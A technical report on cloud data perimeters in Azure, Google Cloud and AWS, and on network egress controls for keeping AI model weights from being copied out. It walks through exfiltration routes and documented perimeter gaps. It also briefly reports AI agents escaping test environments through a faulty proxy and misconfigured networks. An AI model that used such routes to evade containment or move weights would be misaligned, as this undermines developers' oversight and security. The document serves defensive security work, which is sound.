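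According to Microsoft's *Virtual network service endpoint policies for Azure Storage*, the list can include accounts in other tenants, so whoever can edit it can approve B. The policy doesn't cover traffic from the company's own buildings or from most managed services that run inside a virtual network. Azure Machine Learning needs access to some storage accounts that Microsoft manages, which the developer has to allow separately.

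Network security perimeters don't support service endpoint traffic. A training machine should therefore read A through a private endpoint, while the service endpoint policy limits the machine's other storage traffic.

### An attempted copy to another tenant

Suppose the developer has configured all of the following controls:

| Control | Where the developer sets it | If the developer does nothing |
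|---|---|---|
| Private endpoint for A | Training network | Machines use A's public address |
| Enforced perimeter, with `SecuredByPerimeter` | Storage account A | A's own firewall decides |
| Rule against endpoints to outside services | Azure Policy | Administrators with network rights can create them |
| Rule against endpoints from outside tenants | Azure Policy | People with write access to A can approve them |
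| Tenant restrictions | Proxy or device software, and Entra ID | Employees can sign in to private tenants |
| Service endpoint policy | Training subnet | The subnet can reach any storage account |
| Shared keys disabled | Storage account A | Keys work |
| Cross-tenant replication disabled | Storage account A | Depends on the account's age |

The engineer works on a training machine, has permission to read A, and owns B in a private tenant. The engineer can't manage A, the network or the policies. An attempt to copy the weights could meet these controls:

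1. The engineer reads the weights from A through the private endpoint. Azure allows this, because reading them is part of the job.
2. When the engineer tries to sign in to B's tenant with a private login, the proxy adds its header and Entra ID refuses.
3. The engineer instead uses a signed link to B, which needs no sign-in. Tenant restrictions and A's perimeter don't apply. The service endpoint policy refuses the upload, because B isn't on its list.
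4. A private connection to B would avoid the service endpoint policy. The engineer lacks the rights to create one, and Azure Policy would also refuse an administrator who tried.
5. The engineer could ask B's storage service to fetch the file. As Venkatesan S (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, explains, the destination service in such a copy fetches the data directly from the source. The request would reach A at its public address, where the enforced perimeter refuses it.
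6. An attempt to set up replication from A to B also fails. The engineer can't configure A, the replication setting forbids it, and so does the perimeter.

The third step is the weakest because it depends on a single control. If the subnet has no service endpoint policy or equivalent limit on outbound traffic, the machine can upload the weights at cloud network speed even when every other setting in the table works correctly. A Google perimeter or an AWS endpoint policy checks who owns B when the program attempts the same upload, whichever credentials it uses.

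### User discretion and the number of settings

With all these controls in place, the engineer cannot choose where the training machine writes in Azure Storage, because the machine has no path to B. Azure can therefore meet the first condition for that route. This depends on preventing anyone who can read the weights from changing the configuration of the storage account, the subnet or the policies. Someone who can read A and edit the subnet's list of approved accounts can choose the destination. So can someone who can grant an exemption from the Azure Policy rules, or a global administrator who can obtain that power.

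Blocking this copy on Google Cloud requires one perimeter, together with network rules that keep requests on the right route. AWS requires three policies and a similar limit on routes. Azure requires eight controls for the developer in the example, plus further Azure Policy rules to stop managers of individual storage accounts from reversing the settings on A.

The count slightly exaggerates the difference, since some Azure settings are a single switch and an AWS policy can contain many conditions. But the Azure settings are also split among teams. A network team usually controls the subnet, an identity team controls tenant restrictions, and a project team may control the storage account. A missing setting causes no error in normal work, so each team could believe that another had blocked the route.

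These controls become harder to maintain as the Azure environment grows. Azure Policy rules set at the top-level management group can cover new subscriptions, much as the AWS policies cover new accounts, but someone still has to attach a service endpoint policy to each new subnet and add each new storage account to a perimeter. A developer can reduce this work by giving the weights their own subscription and a training subnet that can reach only A's private endpoint and a few approved services. That network limit would block both the private sign-in and the signed link.

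## Complete coverage: requests that a perimeter does not check

Even a rule that nobody can override has no effect on a request that bypasses it. The third condition is based on a principle that security engineers call complete mediation, which requires a mechanism to check every access to every protected resource, each time, against the rules in force at that moment. Anderson's reference monitor had to run on every attempt for this reason. Azure's rules on private endpoints don't meet this requirement, because Azure Policy checks a connection when someone creates it but not when a program uses it.

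No cloud perimeter checks every request, and providers document many of the gaps. Some are design limits that customers can read about and plan around. Others are bugs in the software that should have checked the request, and customers usually learn of these only after the bugs are fixed.

### Unsupported services and methods

Google's perimeters do not support App Engine, which runs customers' web applications. Google Cloud tells customers in *Supported products and limitations* to keep App Engine projects out of perimeters. It also advises customers to enable any unsupported service in a project outside the perimeter. An administrator can still let an App Engine program read protected data by admitting its service account. The perimeter then checks the read but not what the program does with the data, so a developer shouldn't admit such an account to the project that holds the weights.

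Cloud Shell, a browser-based command line that runs on a Google-run machine, is also unsupported. Google treats it as outside the perimeter and denies it access to protected data, unless the user starts it from a device that satisfies the perimeter's access level. An exception written for company laptops can therefore extend to Cloud Shell, which has none of the laptops' controls on uploads.

A perimeter that supports a service doesn't always control all of its methods. Google lists the methods that perimeters can't control, and customers can run a command that prints the methods that perimeters do control for each service. Several of the uncontrolled methods involve resources above the project level. In August 2026, for example, a perimeter could stop people from using the Workload Identity API to create identities for Google's services in its member projects, but not in a folder or the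 whole organisation. In November 2025 Google Cloud recorded a similar limit for Policy Simulator, which predicts the effect of changing permissions. Neither service stores large files, so these gaps matter more for controlling permissions than for preventing the copying of weights.

Some AWS services don't support endpoint policies, and AWS then allows full access through any private endpoint for that service, according to AWS's *Control access to VPC endpoints using endpoint policies*. Two services designed to move large files lacked this support until late 2025. AWS announced it for Transfer Family, a file-transfer service, on 30 September (AWS, 2025) and for DataSync, which copies data in bulk between storage systems, on 1 October (AWS, 2025). Before then, service control policies limited what the developer's own principals could do with both services, but no endpoint policy would have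 restricted a program that used an outside account's credentials.

### Administrative requests and file traffic

A cloud file system or database usually has two interfaces. Administrators send web requests to create, resize or delete it, and programs use a separate protocol to read and write its data. A perimeter may check only the administrative requests.

Google lists NetApp Volumes, a managed file system, as fully supported, but the perimeter doesn't cover reads and writes over NFS and SMB, the two protocols machines use to access a volume's files. An engineer outside the perimeter can't use the administrative interface to alter a volume that holds weights. But once a machine has connected to a volume, only the network and the volume's own settings limit what the machine can copy to or from it.

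For AlloyDB, a managed database, the perimeter likewise protects the administrative interface but not connections to the database itself. Google advises customers to restrict public addresses with a separate organisation-wide policy. Few developers would keep weights in a database. They are much more likely to keep them in a shared file system during training, and weights can be copied from there at full speed, so the NetApp omission is among the most serious that Google documents for keeping weights from being copied out.

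Managed Lustre, a fast file system for large computing jobs, has better coverage in one respect. To move files between Lustre and a storage bucket, the customer must have both in the same perimeter or write an egress rule for Lustre's service identity. The perimeter therefore checks a bulk export to an outside bucket. The label "fully supported" applies to both products, so a developer choosing between file systems should look for this sort of detail.

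### Metadata

Google Cloud designed its perimeters mainly to control data, which it defines as the content stored in a resource, such as the contents of a storage object. Perimeters also manage access to metadata, which it defines as the attributes of the resource or its parent, such as a bucket's name. However, Google warns that people may be able to read or copy some metadata without any perimeter check, and recommends controlling it with ordinary permissions.

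App Topology, which maps how a customer's applications fit together, is one such case. Enabling it allows access to limited metadata, such as application identifiers and the start and end times of recorded operations. It can also read information about applications in projects that do not share a perimeter with the project that manages them. Data Catalog, a search tool for datasets, is stricter. In an example from Google Cloud's *VPC Service Controls perimeters and Data Catalog*, project A is inside a perimeter and project B is outside it. A user with no access to the perimeter can find only project B's metadata.

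Metadata is a poor way to copy weights to an outside account, because a name or label holds only a few dozen characters. It could hold an encryption key, but the key would be useful only to someone who already had the encrypted file.

### AWS actions without an owner to test

The service control policy that blocks requests to outside targets checks `aws:ResourceOrgID`, the identifier of the organisation that owns the target. AWS lists 16 actions in ten services that don't supply this key, plus every action of Elastic Block Store, which provides virtual disks. Six of the 16 set up or accept network connections; `ec2:CreateVpcPeeringConnection`, for example, joins two private networks. None of these actions supplies `aws:ResourceAccount` either, so the administrator can't check the owner's account number instead.

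A broad deny still applies when the key is absent, so it blocks these actions everywhere, including between the developer's own accounts. If staff need one of these actions, an administrator has to exempt it, and nothing then checks who owns the target. In the accounts that hold weights, the developer could keep the deny and exempt only a small infrastructure team whose members can't read the weights.

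EventBridge, which passes messages between programs, doesn't supply the key when it sends events to another account that the customer configured as a target before 2 March 2023. A review of current policies would not reveal these old targets, so someone has to look for them.

### Connections from the provider's own servers

Many cloud services fetch or send data when a customer supplies an address or starts a job. A server in the provider's network makes the connection, so the traffic never passes through the customer's network, and the customer's firewall and endpoint policies don't apply. Only a check inside the provider's service can block the transfer.

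Cloud Build, Google's service for compiling and packaging software, is one example. By default, its worker machines run outside the perimeter even if the customer's project is inside, according to Google Cloud. To let a build read protected files, an administrator has to admit the build's service account, and data can then leave through the workers much as it can through an approved laptop. Customers can avoid this by using a private pool of workers inside the perimeter. However, some of Google's tools need that pool to have public internet access to download configuration files, which gives customers another outbound route to restrict.

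AWS removes some network details from requests between its own services. A policy on the receiving resource may therefore be unable to check which network the original request came from. An administrator can refuse all such requests or allow them based on identity alone.

### Faults disclosed since 2024

Security companies reported all the AWS faults below. Tracebit's *Breaching the data perimeter* covers log delivery, and Varonis' *The Silent Attackers* covers disclosed account numbers. Aviatrix summarised a finding by Sonrai Security about Bedrock, and Upwind reported on AgentCore, AWS's service for running AI agents. Google's entry is bulletin GCP-2024-063 in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025).

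| Date | Service | Kind of gap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AWS CloudTrail | Delivery of logs about denied requests could carry data across the perimeter | AWS changed the delivery |
| December 2024 | Google's interface for Gemini requests with media files | A request feature could bypass the perimeter | Fixed; customers need do nothing |
| June 2025 | AWS CloudTrail network events | Logs of denied requests could disclose the resource owner's account number | AWS released an improvement on 20 June |
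| December 2025 to January 2026 | A new endpoint for AWS Bedrock | AWS did not fully enforce service control policies | Fixed on 26 January |
| April 2026 | AWS Bedrock AgentCore | AWS did not enforce endpoint policies on one call | Fixed in all production regions |
| 2026 | AWS Bedrock AgentCore | AWS's servers make a kind of outgoing connection that the perimeter doesn't restrict | Open when Upwind reported it; AWS was considering new condition keys |

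The basic check, which refuses a copy from a protected bucket to an outside one, did not fail in any of these cases. Four of the six were in services for AI models and agents, which are new and change quickly. The other two were in logging. AWS (2024) explained that the network events, introduced in preview in September 2024, let endpoint owners see which requests their policies denied, so a tool for monitoring the perimeter also had a small leak.

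The table is a poor guide to how much damage the faults could have done. Google rated its own fault as medium severity, and AWS said that the Bedrock fault affected no customers. For the roughly seven and a half weeks that the Bedrock fault lasted, a customer with correctly written policies had less protection than those policies should have provided.

A perimeter may also offer no protection against a fault in the provider's software. In September 2025, Google discovered that some of its internal proxies were sending answers from certain third-party AI models to the wrong recipients, and it finished the repairs within days. The requests could be legitimate, so a rule that checked their source and target would not have blocked them.

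### Google's rewards for perimeter faults

Google launched a reward programme for faults in its cloud products in October 2024. The following month, Winstead (2024), in *Think Outside the Perimeter*, invited researchers to look for ways around VPC Service Controls, a Tier 1 product in the programme. Eligible findings include ways to upload protected resources outside the perimeter or gain access by posing as someone else.

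Winstead, a programme manager at Google, pointed out that the product protected more than 100 services and invited researchers to look beyond storage, including at techniques that combine several services. Outside help is sensible here because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of services, and no internal team is likely to test them all. Anyone can start with a free trial account.

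The programme also commits Google to treating a way around the perimeter as a fault that needs fixing. Providers do not always agree that such a route is a fault. AWS regards the outgoing connection in the last row of the table as standard behaviour for a sign-in protocol, and is considering a further control as an extra precaution. When an approved user runs a BigQuery query in a browser, the results reach the user's computer, and the user can save them anywhere. Google says the perimeter is working as intended in this case, but concedes that the user has got round the restriction on the data.

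Published results give little evidence of how well the programme works. Winstead gave no figures, and Google credits researchers on its public reports page only when they ask, so counting the reports there would miss some valid ones. Bulletin GCP-2024-063 appeared 24 days after the invitation, but Google did not name a finder in it, and the timing may be a coincidence.

The AWS cases are better evidence that outsiders find faults a provider has missed. They can't show how many faults remain, which was Anderson's objection to relying on tiger teams.

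### Whether coverage can ever be complete

Cloud providers keep launching services, and each one may give data a new way out. If perimeter support comes later than the service, there will always be some services that a perimeter can't check, however diligent the provider is.

AgentCore fits this pattern. An early version of AWS's *VPC interface endpoints* lists private endpoints for the service in four regions, and none for administrative operations. Endpoint policies could restrict callers with AWS identities but not those who signed in through OAuth, a common web standard. AWS added private endpoints for most administrative operations in March 2026, according to its *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. That month, AgentCore's runtime also gained support for the condition key that identifies the endpoint owner's organisation. Older services have gaps too. Until May 2026, AWS did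 not apply endpoint policies to the call that IAM Roles Anywhere uses to issue temporary credentials to machines outside AWS, according to AWS's *IAM Roles Anywhere now enforces VPC endpoint policies for the CreateSession API* (2026).

The best reply is that a perimeter can block a service without supporting it. If training machines reach Google only through the restricted address range, Google blocks unsupported services by default. A new service then starts out unreachable, and slow support inconveniences the people who want to use it.

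We can test this reply against the 2026 entries in Google Cloud's *VPC Service Controls* release notes. Between 7 January and 26 August, 24 services gained preview or full support, about three a month. Several could handle weights or the machines that use them, including Managed Lustre, Cluster Director (which manages large computing clusters) and Cloud FTP. Five of the 24 went from preview to full support in that time. This took three days for Oracle's database service and nearly seven months for Gemini Cloud Assist. The notes don't give the services' launch dates, so we can't tell from them whether Google is catching up.

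This backlog was mostly harmless for a network on the restricted range, because the services should have been unreachable until they gained support, except for any that Google already carried on the range because supported services depended on them. Google was also cautious in April when it withdrew support for a preview feature of Gemini Cloud Assist. It blocked the feature from inside perimeters and told customers who wanted it to send their requests from outside.

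The reply is weaker when a service first becomes supported, because the service can become reachable on the restricted range before the perimeter checks requests to it. Those checks begin only after an administrator adds the service to the list of restricted services. Until then, the training machines may be able to send data to an outside account on that service. An administrator can prevent this by using the VPC accessible services setting to limit the machines to a short list of approved services. In August Google previewed a tool that looks for perimeters without this limit and for mismatches between the two lists, which suggests that such mistakes are common enough to be worth detecting.

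Default denial is also hard to maintain when it stops people's jobs from running. In its troubleshooting advice for Kubernetes, software that many companies use to manage groups of machines, Google recommends against the accessible services setting because it can stop clusters from adding machines automatically. The reason given is that the autoscaling service is unsupported, but Google's product list now shows that service as fully supported. An administrator who followed the old advice would have given up a useful restriction to avoid a problem that may no longer exist.

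Networks that need unsupported services are less protected, because Google's wider private route allows those services by default. Service patterns can now narrow that route, but the perimeter still does not check requests sent through a permitted interface to an unsupported service.

AWS customers have to set up the network to block services by default. Each service needs its own endpoint, so a developer can remove the training network's internet access and create endpoints only for the few services that the jobs use and that support endpoint policies. The training machines then have no route to a new AWS service. On Azure, customers have to use the subnet's outbound rules to do this, because the training machines can't join a network security perimeter.

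Blocking unsupported services doesn't protect against omissions and faults in supported ones. NetApp Volumes, for example, has full support, and the Gemini interface in Google's 2024 bulletin belonged to a service that perimeters were meant to protect. Limiting the training machines to a few services reduces this risk too. If a job can use only storage, encryption keys and logging, someone who controls it can't exploit a fault in the provider's newest agent product. The log faults of 2024 and 2025 show that even this short list can contain a gap.

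## Outbound network traffic from machines that hold decrypted weights

A program that has read the weights can send them to a file-sharing site or a rented server in another country over an ordinary connection, without using a cloud service. Google Cloud states that its perimeter does not block such third-party services. The AWS policies do not check the connection, and an Azure perimeter cannot include the training machine.

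Stopping a machine from sending out the decrypted weights it holds requires rules on the network itself. Google Cloud describes its perimeter as a complement to such rules, and neither can replace the other.

### Why encrypted storage does not protect loaded weights

Storage encryption protects the weights from someone who steals a disk, or who can read the bucket but can't use the key. That protection ends when a job loads the model. The storage service checks that the job's identity may use the key, decrypts the file and sends the contents to the machine, which copies the weights into the memory of its AI chips. The weights have to be decrypted because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are far too slow for large models. Once they are loaded, any program with enough control of the machine can read them without using the key.

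According to OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, weights differ from other valuable software assets because they must be constantly available. A developer can't keep weights in a device that never reveals them, as a software company can with the key that signs its releases, while thousands of machines are using those weights to answer questions.

Encryption can also hinder the defender. Most outbound connections are encrypted, so network equipment can record the data's destination and volume, but not its contents.

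### Closing the routes to the internet

Google Cloud's tutorial on setting up a perimeter for a private network includes most of the steps for closing these routes, and AWS and Azure have equivalents.

The administrator starts by creating the machine without a public address, so nobody on the internet can open a connection to it. The machine may still be able to open connections itself, because many private networks include a translation service that gives outgoing traffic a shared public address.

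Removing the default internet route stops machines that hold decrypted weights from sending them directly to a file-sharing site. A network's route table lists where to send packets for each range of addresses, and the default route covers every address not listed elsewhere, including the site's. The weights can still get out indirectly if the developer has connected the training network to an office or to another private network with its own internet connection.

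The machines still need storage, encryption keys and logging. In the tutorial, the administrator creates a private endpoint at 10.0.1.1 for the services that a perimeter can protect, much like the restricted address range. Requests to those services then stay off the internet. The perimeter still has to stop writes to outside accounts, and a cloud service that delivers data on request may be able to reach the internet even when the machine can't.

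Most jobs also use services outside the cloud provider's, for example to download software packages or report results to a tracking service. For these, the developer can set up an allowlisting proxy, which refuses any destination not on its list. The list usually consists of site names, which recreates the two-bucket problem. If a code-hosting site is on the list, the proxy allows uploads to anyone's account there. A developer can avoid some of these entries by keeping its own copies of packages inside the perimeter, so that training machines never contact the public source.

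The proxy itself can also have flaws. GitLab (2026) attributes an AI agent's escape from a test environment to a flaw in a package proxy on the environment's allowlist. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised how it contains its own agents because of failures along permitted outbound paths. Anthropic's engineers write that they have put the most effort into containment, and that many of their most surprising security failures also occurred there.

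Firewall rules restrict outbound traffic to the private endpoint and the proxy. The tutorial uses one rule that denies all outbound traffic, at priority 65534, and another that allows encrypted web traffic to the endpoint's address, 10.0.1.1, at priority 1000. Google gives precedence to the lower number, so the machine can reach only the endpoint. A developer with a proxy would add a third rule allowing traffic to the proxy's address. Without the deny rule, Google's built-in rules allow outbound traffic to any address the network has a route to. Rules of this kind check addresses and ports, so they can't distinguish a log message from a piece of the weights sent to the same permitted address.

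Name lookups need a separate filter. Before a program connects to a site, it sends a query for the site's address to a name server, which may forward the query to a server run by the site's owner. The query can therefore carry a little data to an outsider even if the firewall blocks every connection that follows. Firewall rules often don't cover queries to the cloud provider's own name server. The tutorial redirects lookups of Google's service names to the private endpoint but doesn't block lookups of other names, so the developer should configure the name server to answer only for approved ones. A name holds at most about 250 characters, so sending out a terabyte would take more than four billion lookups. Counting lookups would reveal a transfer of that size, but a password or an encryption key would fit in a single lookup.

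A mistake in any of these settings can go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which AI models under test gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly offline environment to the internet. The earliest went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to first have the model try to get out of the environment under close supervision.

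### Limits on outbound volume

Most networks have to let some traffic out, but the developer can limit how much. Weights suit this defence because they are so large. The time needed to send a copy is

time = size / rate

The table applies the formula to a 1 TB model at three rates. At the slowest, 5 kB every three seconds, a training job can send about 800 words of text each time, which is plenty for reporting its progress.

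| Limit on each machine | Full 1 TB copy, one machine | Copy compressed to 0.5 TB, one machine | Compressed copy split over 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MB per second | 2.8 hours | 1.4 hours | 50 seconds |
| 1 MB per second | 11.6 days | 5.8 days | 1.4 hours |
| 5 kB every three seconds | 19 years | 9.5 years | 35 days |

Compressing the weights helps a thief who will accept a slightly worse copy, although weights already stored at four bits per number can be compressed much less. Splitting the copy helps more, because a large model runs on many machines and each can send a different part. The developer should therefore set the limit on outbound traffic at a shared exit that all the machines use, so that sending from more machines doesn't let the thief send more data.

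A rate limit only delays the copy, which helps only if someone notices in time. The highest safe rate is the size of the weights divided by the time the security team needs to detect and stop the copying. If the team needs a day, the limit for a 1 TB model is 11.6 MB per second. Google took 19 months to find the first of Ding's uploads, and keeping a terabyte from leaving in that time would require a limit of about 20 kB per second. A per-second limit should also come with a running total over weeks or months, because a slow copy can stay below any alarm that detects only sudden peaks.

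### Machines that have to send answers out

A training job needs very little outbound traffic, since it saves new versions of the weights to storage inside the perimeter. A serving machine, however, has to send answers to customers. If one machine serves 100 people at once and produces 50 tokens (short pieces of text) per second for each, at about four bytes per token, it sends 20 kB of answers per second. Sending a terabyte at that rate would take about 19 months, and the developer can't limit the machine's outbound traffic to a lower rate without cutting customers off.

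For 1,000 such machines, the answers add up to 20 MB per second, enough to carry a terabyte in just under 14 hours. But a thief who used all of that capacity would leave no room for the answers, and customers would complain within minutes. To copy the weights without being noticed, a thief can use only the gap between normal traffic and the limit. If the limit at the shared exit is 10% above normal traffic, the gap is 2 MB per second and copying the terabyte takes nearly six days. The gap widens at night, when fewer people use the service, unless the developer ties the limit to the number of tokens the models have produced.

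A program could also disguise pieces of the weights as answers. The total volume would then look normal, and a list of approved destinations would not help, because anyone can become a customer. Checking the answers might help. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a prototype, running on its live service, that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. The company built it to detect tampering with its models, but a similar check could in principle reject an "answer" that the model did not produce, provided the check ran on a machine that the intruder doesn't control.

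### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic introduced egress bandwidth controls in May 2025. "Egress" here refers to network traffic, unlike in Google's egress rules. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the controls as preliminary and more experimental than the company's other measures, most of which follow established practice. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that copying the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised many of its systems. The public summary, *Activating ASL3 protections*, adds that security systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use.

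To set limits, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. A developer that hasn't done this probably can't tell whether a limit of 1 MB per second would be harmless or stop half its jobs.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes the company's model weights as "multi-terabyte" and lists the bandwidth controls first among the notable protections for them. The report says the controls make large-scale copying slower and easier to detect, partly because employees watch for jobs that use unusual amounts of bandwidth. This is a more modest claim than the 2025 goal. The report gives no rates, so outsiders can't put the company's limits into the formula. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve these protections.

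The same list includes a control that uses the cloud's own policies to stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter, so Anthropic combines a data perimeter with outbound network limits. Another control rejects operations on sensitive resources from unapproved networks, even if the caller has valid credentials.

Anthropic later introduced, or at least later announced, a default block on all outbound traffic. In its August 2026 account, it lists this setting for its computing clusters among the results of a company-wide security effort that began in April. Presumably, at least some clusters had allowed more traffic until then. A default block makes mistakes easier to notice, because a job fails and someone will report it if a destination it needs was never allowed, while under default access a destination that someone forgot to block may stay open unnoticed for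 years.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes the same approach for the company's research network, which denies outbound traffic by default and allows only listed external paths. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in July 2025 that OpenAI denied internet connections by default within its internal systems and had air-gapped parts of its infrastructure, leaving those parts with no network connection to the outside. According to SecurityWeek, the company redrew its network boundaries in 2026 so that taking over a single job isn't enough to give an intruder internet access. This is a sensible response to the proxy problem, because one faulty component is no longer enough to open a route.

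Complete isolation would remove the need to choose a rate, but it makes research much harder. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and that bandwidth limits were a step in that direction. By May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In October it reported that it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation reduces productivity, but had not given the matching physical security the same attention. It also said it planned to move some serving systems into isolated environments soon. Those systems would still have to receive questions and send answers, so the limits on answer traffic would still apply.

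### Keys released only to approved software

Confidential computing reduces the number of machines and programs that can decrypt the weights in the first place. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud provider's own software on the same hardware can't read it, and some recent AI chips have a similar mode. A developer can combine this with attestation, a signed statement from the chip about the software it is running:

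1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the key in a key service. A policy on the key identifies the approved software by its hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. When a machine starts, the chip computes the hash of the software that the machine has loaded. It signs the result with a secret that the manufacturer built in.
3. The machine sends this statement to the key service, which checks the signature and compares the hash with the policy.
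4. If they match, the service releases the key in a form that only that machine can use.

Ordinary storage encryption lets any caller with the right identity use the key, including a thief with a stolen login. With attested release, the thief would also need a machine running the approved software. An encrypted file copied to an outside account stays unreadable there. Attested release therefore comes closer than a perimeter does to meeting the second condition, protection that follows the data. It also makes the customer less dependent on the provider's software, which has the role of Lampson's supervisor, although the customer now has to trust the chip maker.

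Attestation shows which software started, but not whether it has flaws or what it will do later. If a developer approves an image that contains a hostile library, the approved hash includes the library, so the service still releases the key. The library can then read the decrypted weights and use whatever network access the machine allows, so the developer still needs the same firewall rules and volume limits.

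A developer can link the two defences by including the machine's outbound rules in the software that the chip measures. A machine with altered rules then gets no key. This doesn't help if an intruder changes the rules after the machine starts, so the surrounding network should enforce its own copy.

Attested release suits serving better than training. A company can review each new version of its serving software, but researchers may change training code many times a day, and every change produces a new hash. If researchers can approve their own versions, they can also approve one that sends the weights out. In February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company considered studying whether confidential computing could cover all of its model research and development. It also considered a trial in which staff would use models only through a programming interface and never handle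 the raw weights, which would leave fewer machines to guard. By April it had chosen two other projects, the isolated research environment and the check on model outputs.

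## Managed machine-learning platforms and model registries

Route tables and firewall rules work only on a network that the developer controls. On a managed machine-learning platform, the developer supplies code and settings, and the provider runs the job on machines in the provider's own account and network. The job needs the weights, so they are loaded onto a machine whose outbound traffic the developer's rules may not cover.

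These platforms also include a model registry, a catalogue of trained models that records each version and where its files are. According to Microsoft, teams often develop a model in one workspace and deploy it in another, and before registries they had to download the model and register it again. Avoiding that download improves security, but a registry's sharing commands are another way to move weights to an outside account.

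### Google's Agent Platform

Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform has taken over the features of Vertex AI, Google's earlier machine-learning platform, according to ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment*. Google Cloud lists these artifacts as unable to leave a perimeter that protects the platform:

- training data for custom models and for AutoML, Google's tool for automated training
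- models that the customer created
- models that the customer found with Neural Architecture Search, an automated search for model designs
- requests for online inferences, which a deployed model answers immediately
- results of batch inference, in which a model processes many inputs in one job
- Gemini models

The list includes models, but exporting a model saves its files to Cloud Storage, so the perimeter has to restrict that service too.

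By default, the Vertex AI interface is reachable from the internet, though callers need permission to use it. A perimeter closes this public access, which a private endpoint leaves open. Google also stops models inside a perimeter from fetching live web pages, because the requests could carry data out. The fault described in bulletin GCP-2024-063 was in how Vertex AI handled Gemini requests.

#### The network that Google runs

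Google runs custom training jobs, pipelines (jobs with several steps) and private serving endpoints in what it calls a producer network. This network has a default route to the internet, so a job's connections can leave from Google's side without passing through the developer's firewall. A perimeter's effect on this traffic depends on how the developer's network connects to Google's.

Some customers join the two networks by peering, which lets machines in each reach the other. An administrator then has to enable a separate setting, VPC Service Controls for peerings, which removes the default internet route and directs lookups of Google's service names to the restricted address range. If the administrator creates the perimeter but forgets this setting, the internet route could stay open. The setting affects every supported Google-managed service in the producer network, so for customers who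 can't change them all at once, Google describes how to put these services behind a separate network.

Other customers use a Private Service Connect interface, which connects Google's machines to the customer's network. In this setup, Google blocks the platform's default internet access once the project is in a perimeter. If a job needs the internet, the administrator has to route its traffic through a proxy in the developer's network. The developer can then apply to that traffic the same destination lists and volume limits it uses for its own machines.

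Blocking the internet also stops jobs from installing packages from the Python Package Index, the main public source of Python software. The developer can instead build the packages into the job's container (a bundle of software that runs as a unit) or keep them in Artifact Registry, Google's package store. Google Cloud also gives every project access to some of its own repositories, including deep-learning containers, regardless of perimeters. These are read-only, so a job cannot use them to send weights out.

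The platform's request and response logging doesn't work with a perimeter, so a developer that wants to check a model's answers for disguised pieces of the weights has to record those answers in its own serving software.

#### The order of setup

Adding a project to a perimeter does not secure AI agents already deployed in the project on Agent Runtime, the platform's service for running agents. Google Cloud warns that these agents keep their access to the public internet. With a Private Service Connect interface, however, Agent Runtime provides no direct internet access even without a perimeter.

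Endpoints, the addresses at which the platform serves models, fail more safely than agents because staff will soon notice a broken endpoint, while an agent with too much network access keeps working normally. If someone created an endpoint before its project joined a perimeter, deploying a model to it fails, and if it is a shared public endpoint, requests to it fail too. Deployment also fails if an administrator removes a project from a perimeter after someone created an endpoint inside it.

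Google's October 2026 update, which lets whole folders join a perimeter, reduces this risk for new projects because they are inside from the start. It may increase the risk for existing projects, because an administrator who moves one into a protected folder could reasonably assume that the perimeter now covers its agents. The developer should redeploy every agent after such a move.

### Amazon SageMaker

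SageMaker AI runs training and serving jobs in a private network by default, but their containers reach storage over the internet, according to AWS's *Give SageMaker AI Access to Resources in your Amazon VPC*. The containers can also reach other internet sites, and AWS warns in *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* (2026) that a malicious user or hostile code in a public software library could send data to a remote host.

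A developer can connect a job to their own private network, where their firewall rules and endpoint policies apply. AWS notes that this takes more work and that customers may configure the network incorrectly. The stricter alternative is network isolation, in which the container can't make any outbound connection, even to S3, and has no AWS credentials. If a training job uses several machines, its containers can communicate only with each other. AWS requires this mode for software and models from its marketplace. Two of AWS's own containers, Chainer and SageMaker AI Reinforcement Learning, don't support it because they need access to S3.

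An isolated job still needs to read weights and save new ones. SageMaker transfers these files outside the container, using an identity called an execution role that the customer creates for the platform. A malicious library in the container cannot send the weights over a network, but it can write them to the job's output, which SageMaker uploads to the location specified in the job's settings.

The person who starts the job chooses that location and could name a bucket in a private account. The service control policy (SCP) against writes to outside buckets prevents this, because the execution role belongs to the developer's organisation, but isolating the container does not. If the job is connected to the developer's private network, SageMaker sends the transfer through that network, so an S3 endpoint policy there can also block it.

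The network settings offer weaker protection because they are set separately for each job. An administrator can restrict SageMaker Studio, the platform's workbench for researchers, to a private network, but jobs started from Studio don't inherit the restriction, according to AWS's *Network management*. Researchers have to set it for every job. The security team can take this choice away from them with an SCP that uses the condition key `sagemaker:NetworkIsolation` to deny requests to create training jobs or models without network isolation.

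#### Sharing a registered model

SageMaker's registry keeps the versions of a model in a model package group. The owner can share a group with another account by attaching a policy to the group or by using AWS Resource Access Manager (RAM), a general service for sharing resources. In RAM's console, the owner can allow sharing with anyone or only within the organisation, according to AWS's *Set up discoverability* (2026). The other account must then accept an invitation.

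Sharing a group does not necessarily give away the weights. AWS distinguishes in *Cross-account discoverability* between seeing a shared group and being able to use it. To deploy a model from another account, the recipient needs access to four things, which AWS's *Deploy a Model from the Registry* sets out:

1. the model package group
2. the repository that holds the serving software
3. the S3 bucket that holds the weights
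4. the key that encrypts them

Resource control policies (RCPs) don't cover SageMaker, but they do cover the services behind the other three items. If the developer's RCPs deny outside principals access to those services, a mistaken share could reveal the registry entry, including the model's description, but the recipient couldn't read the weights.

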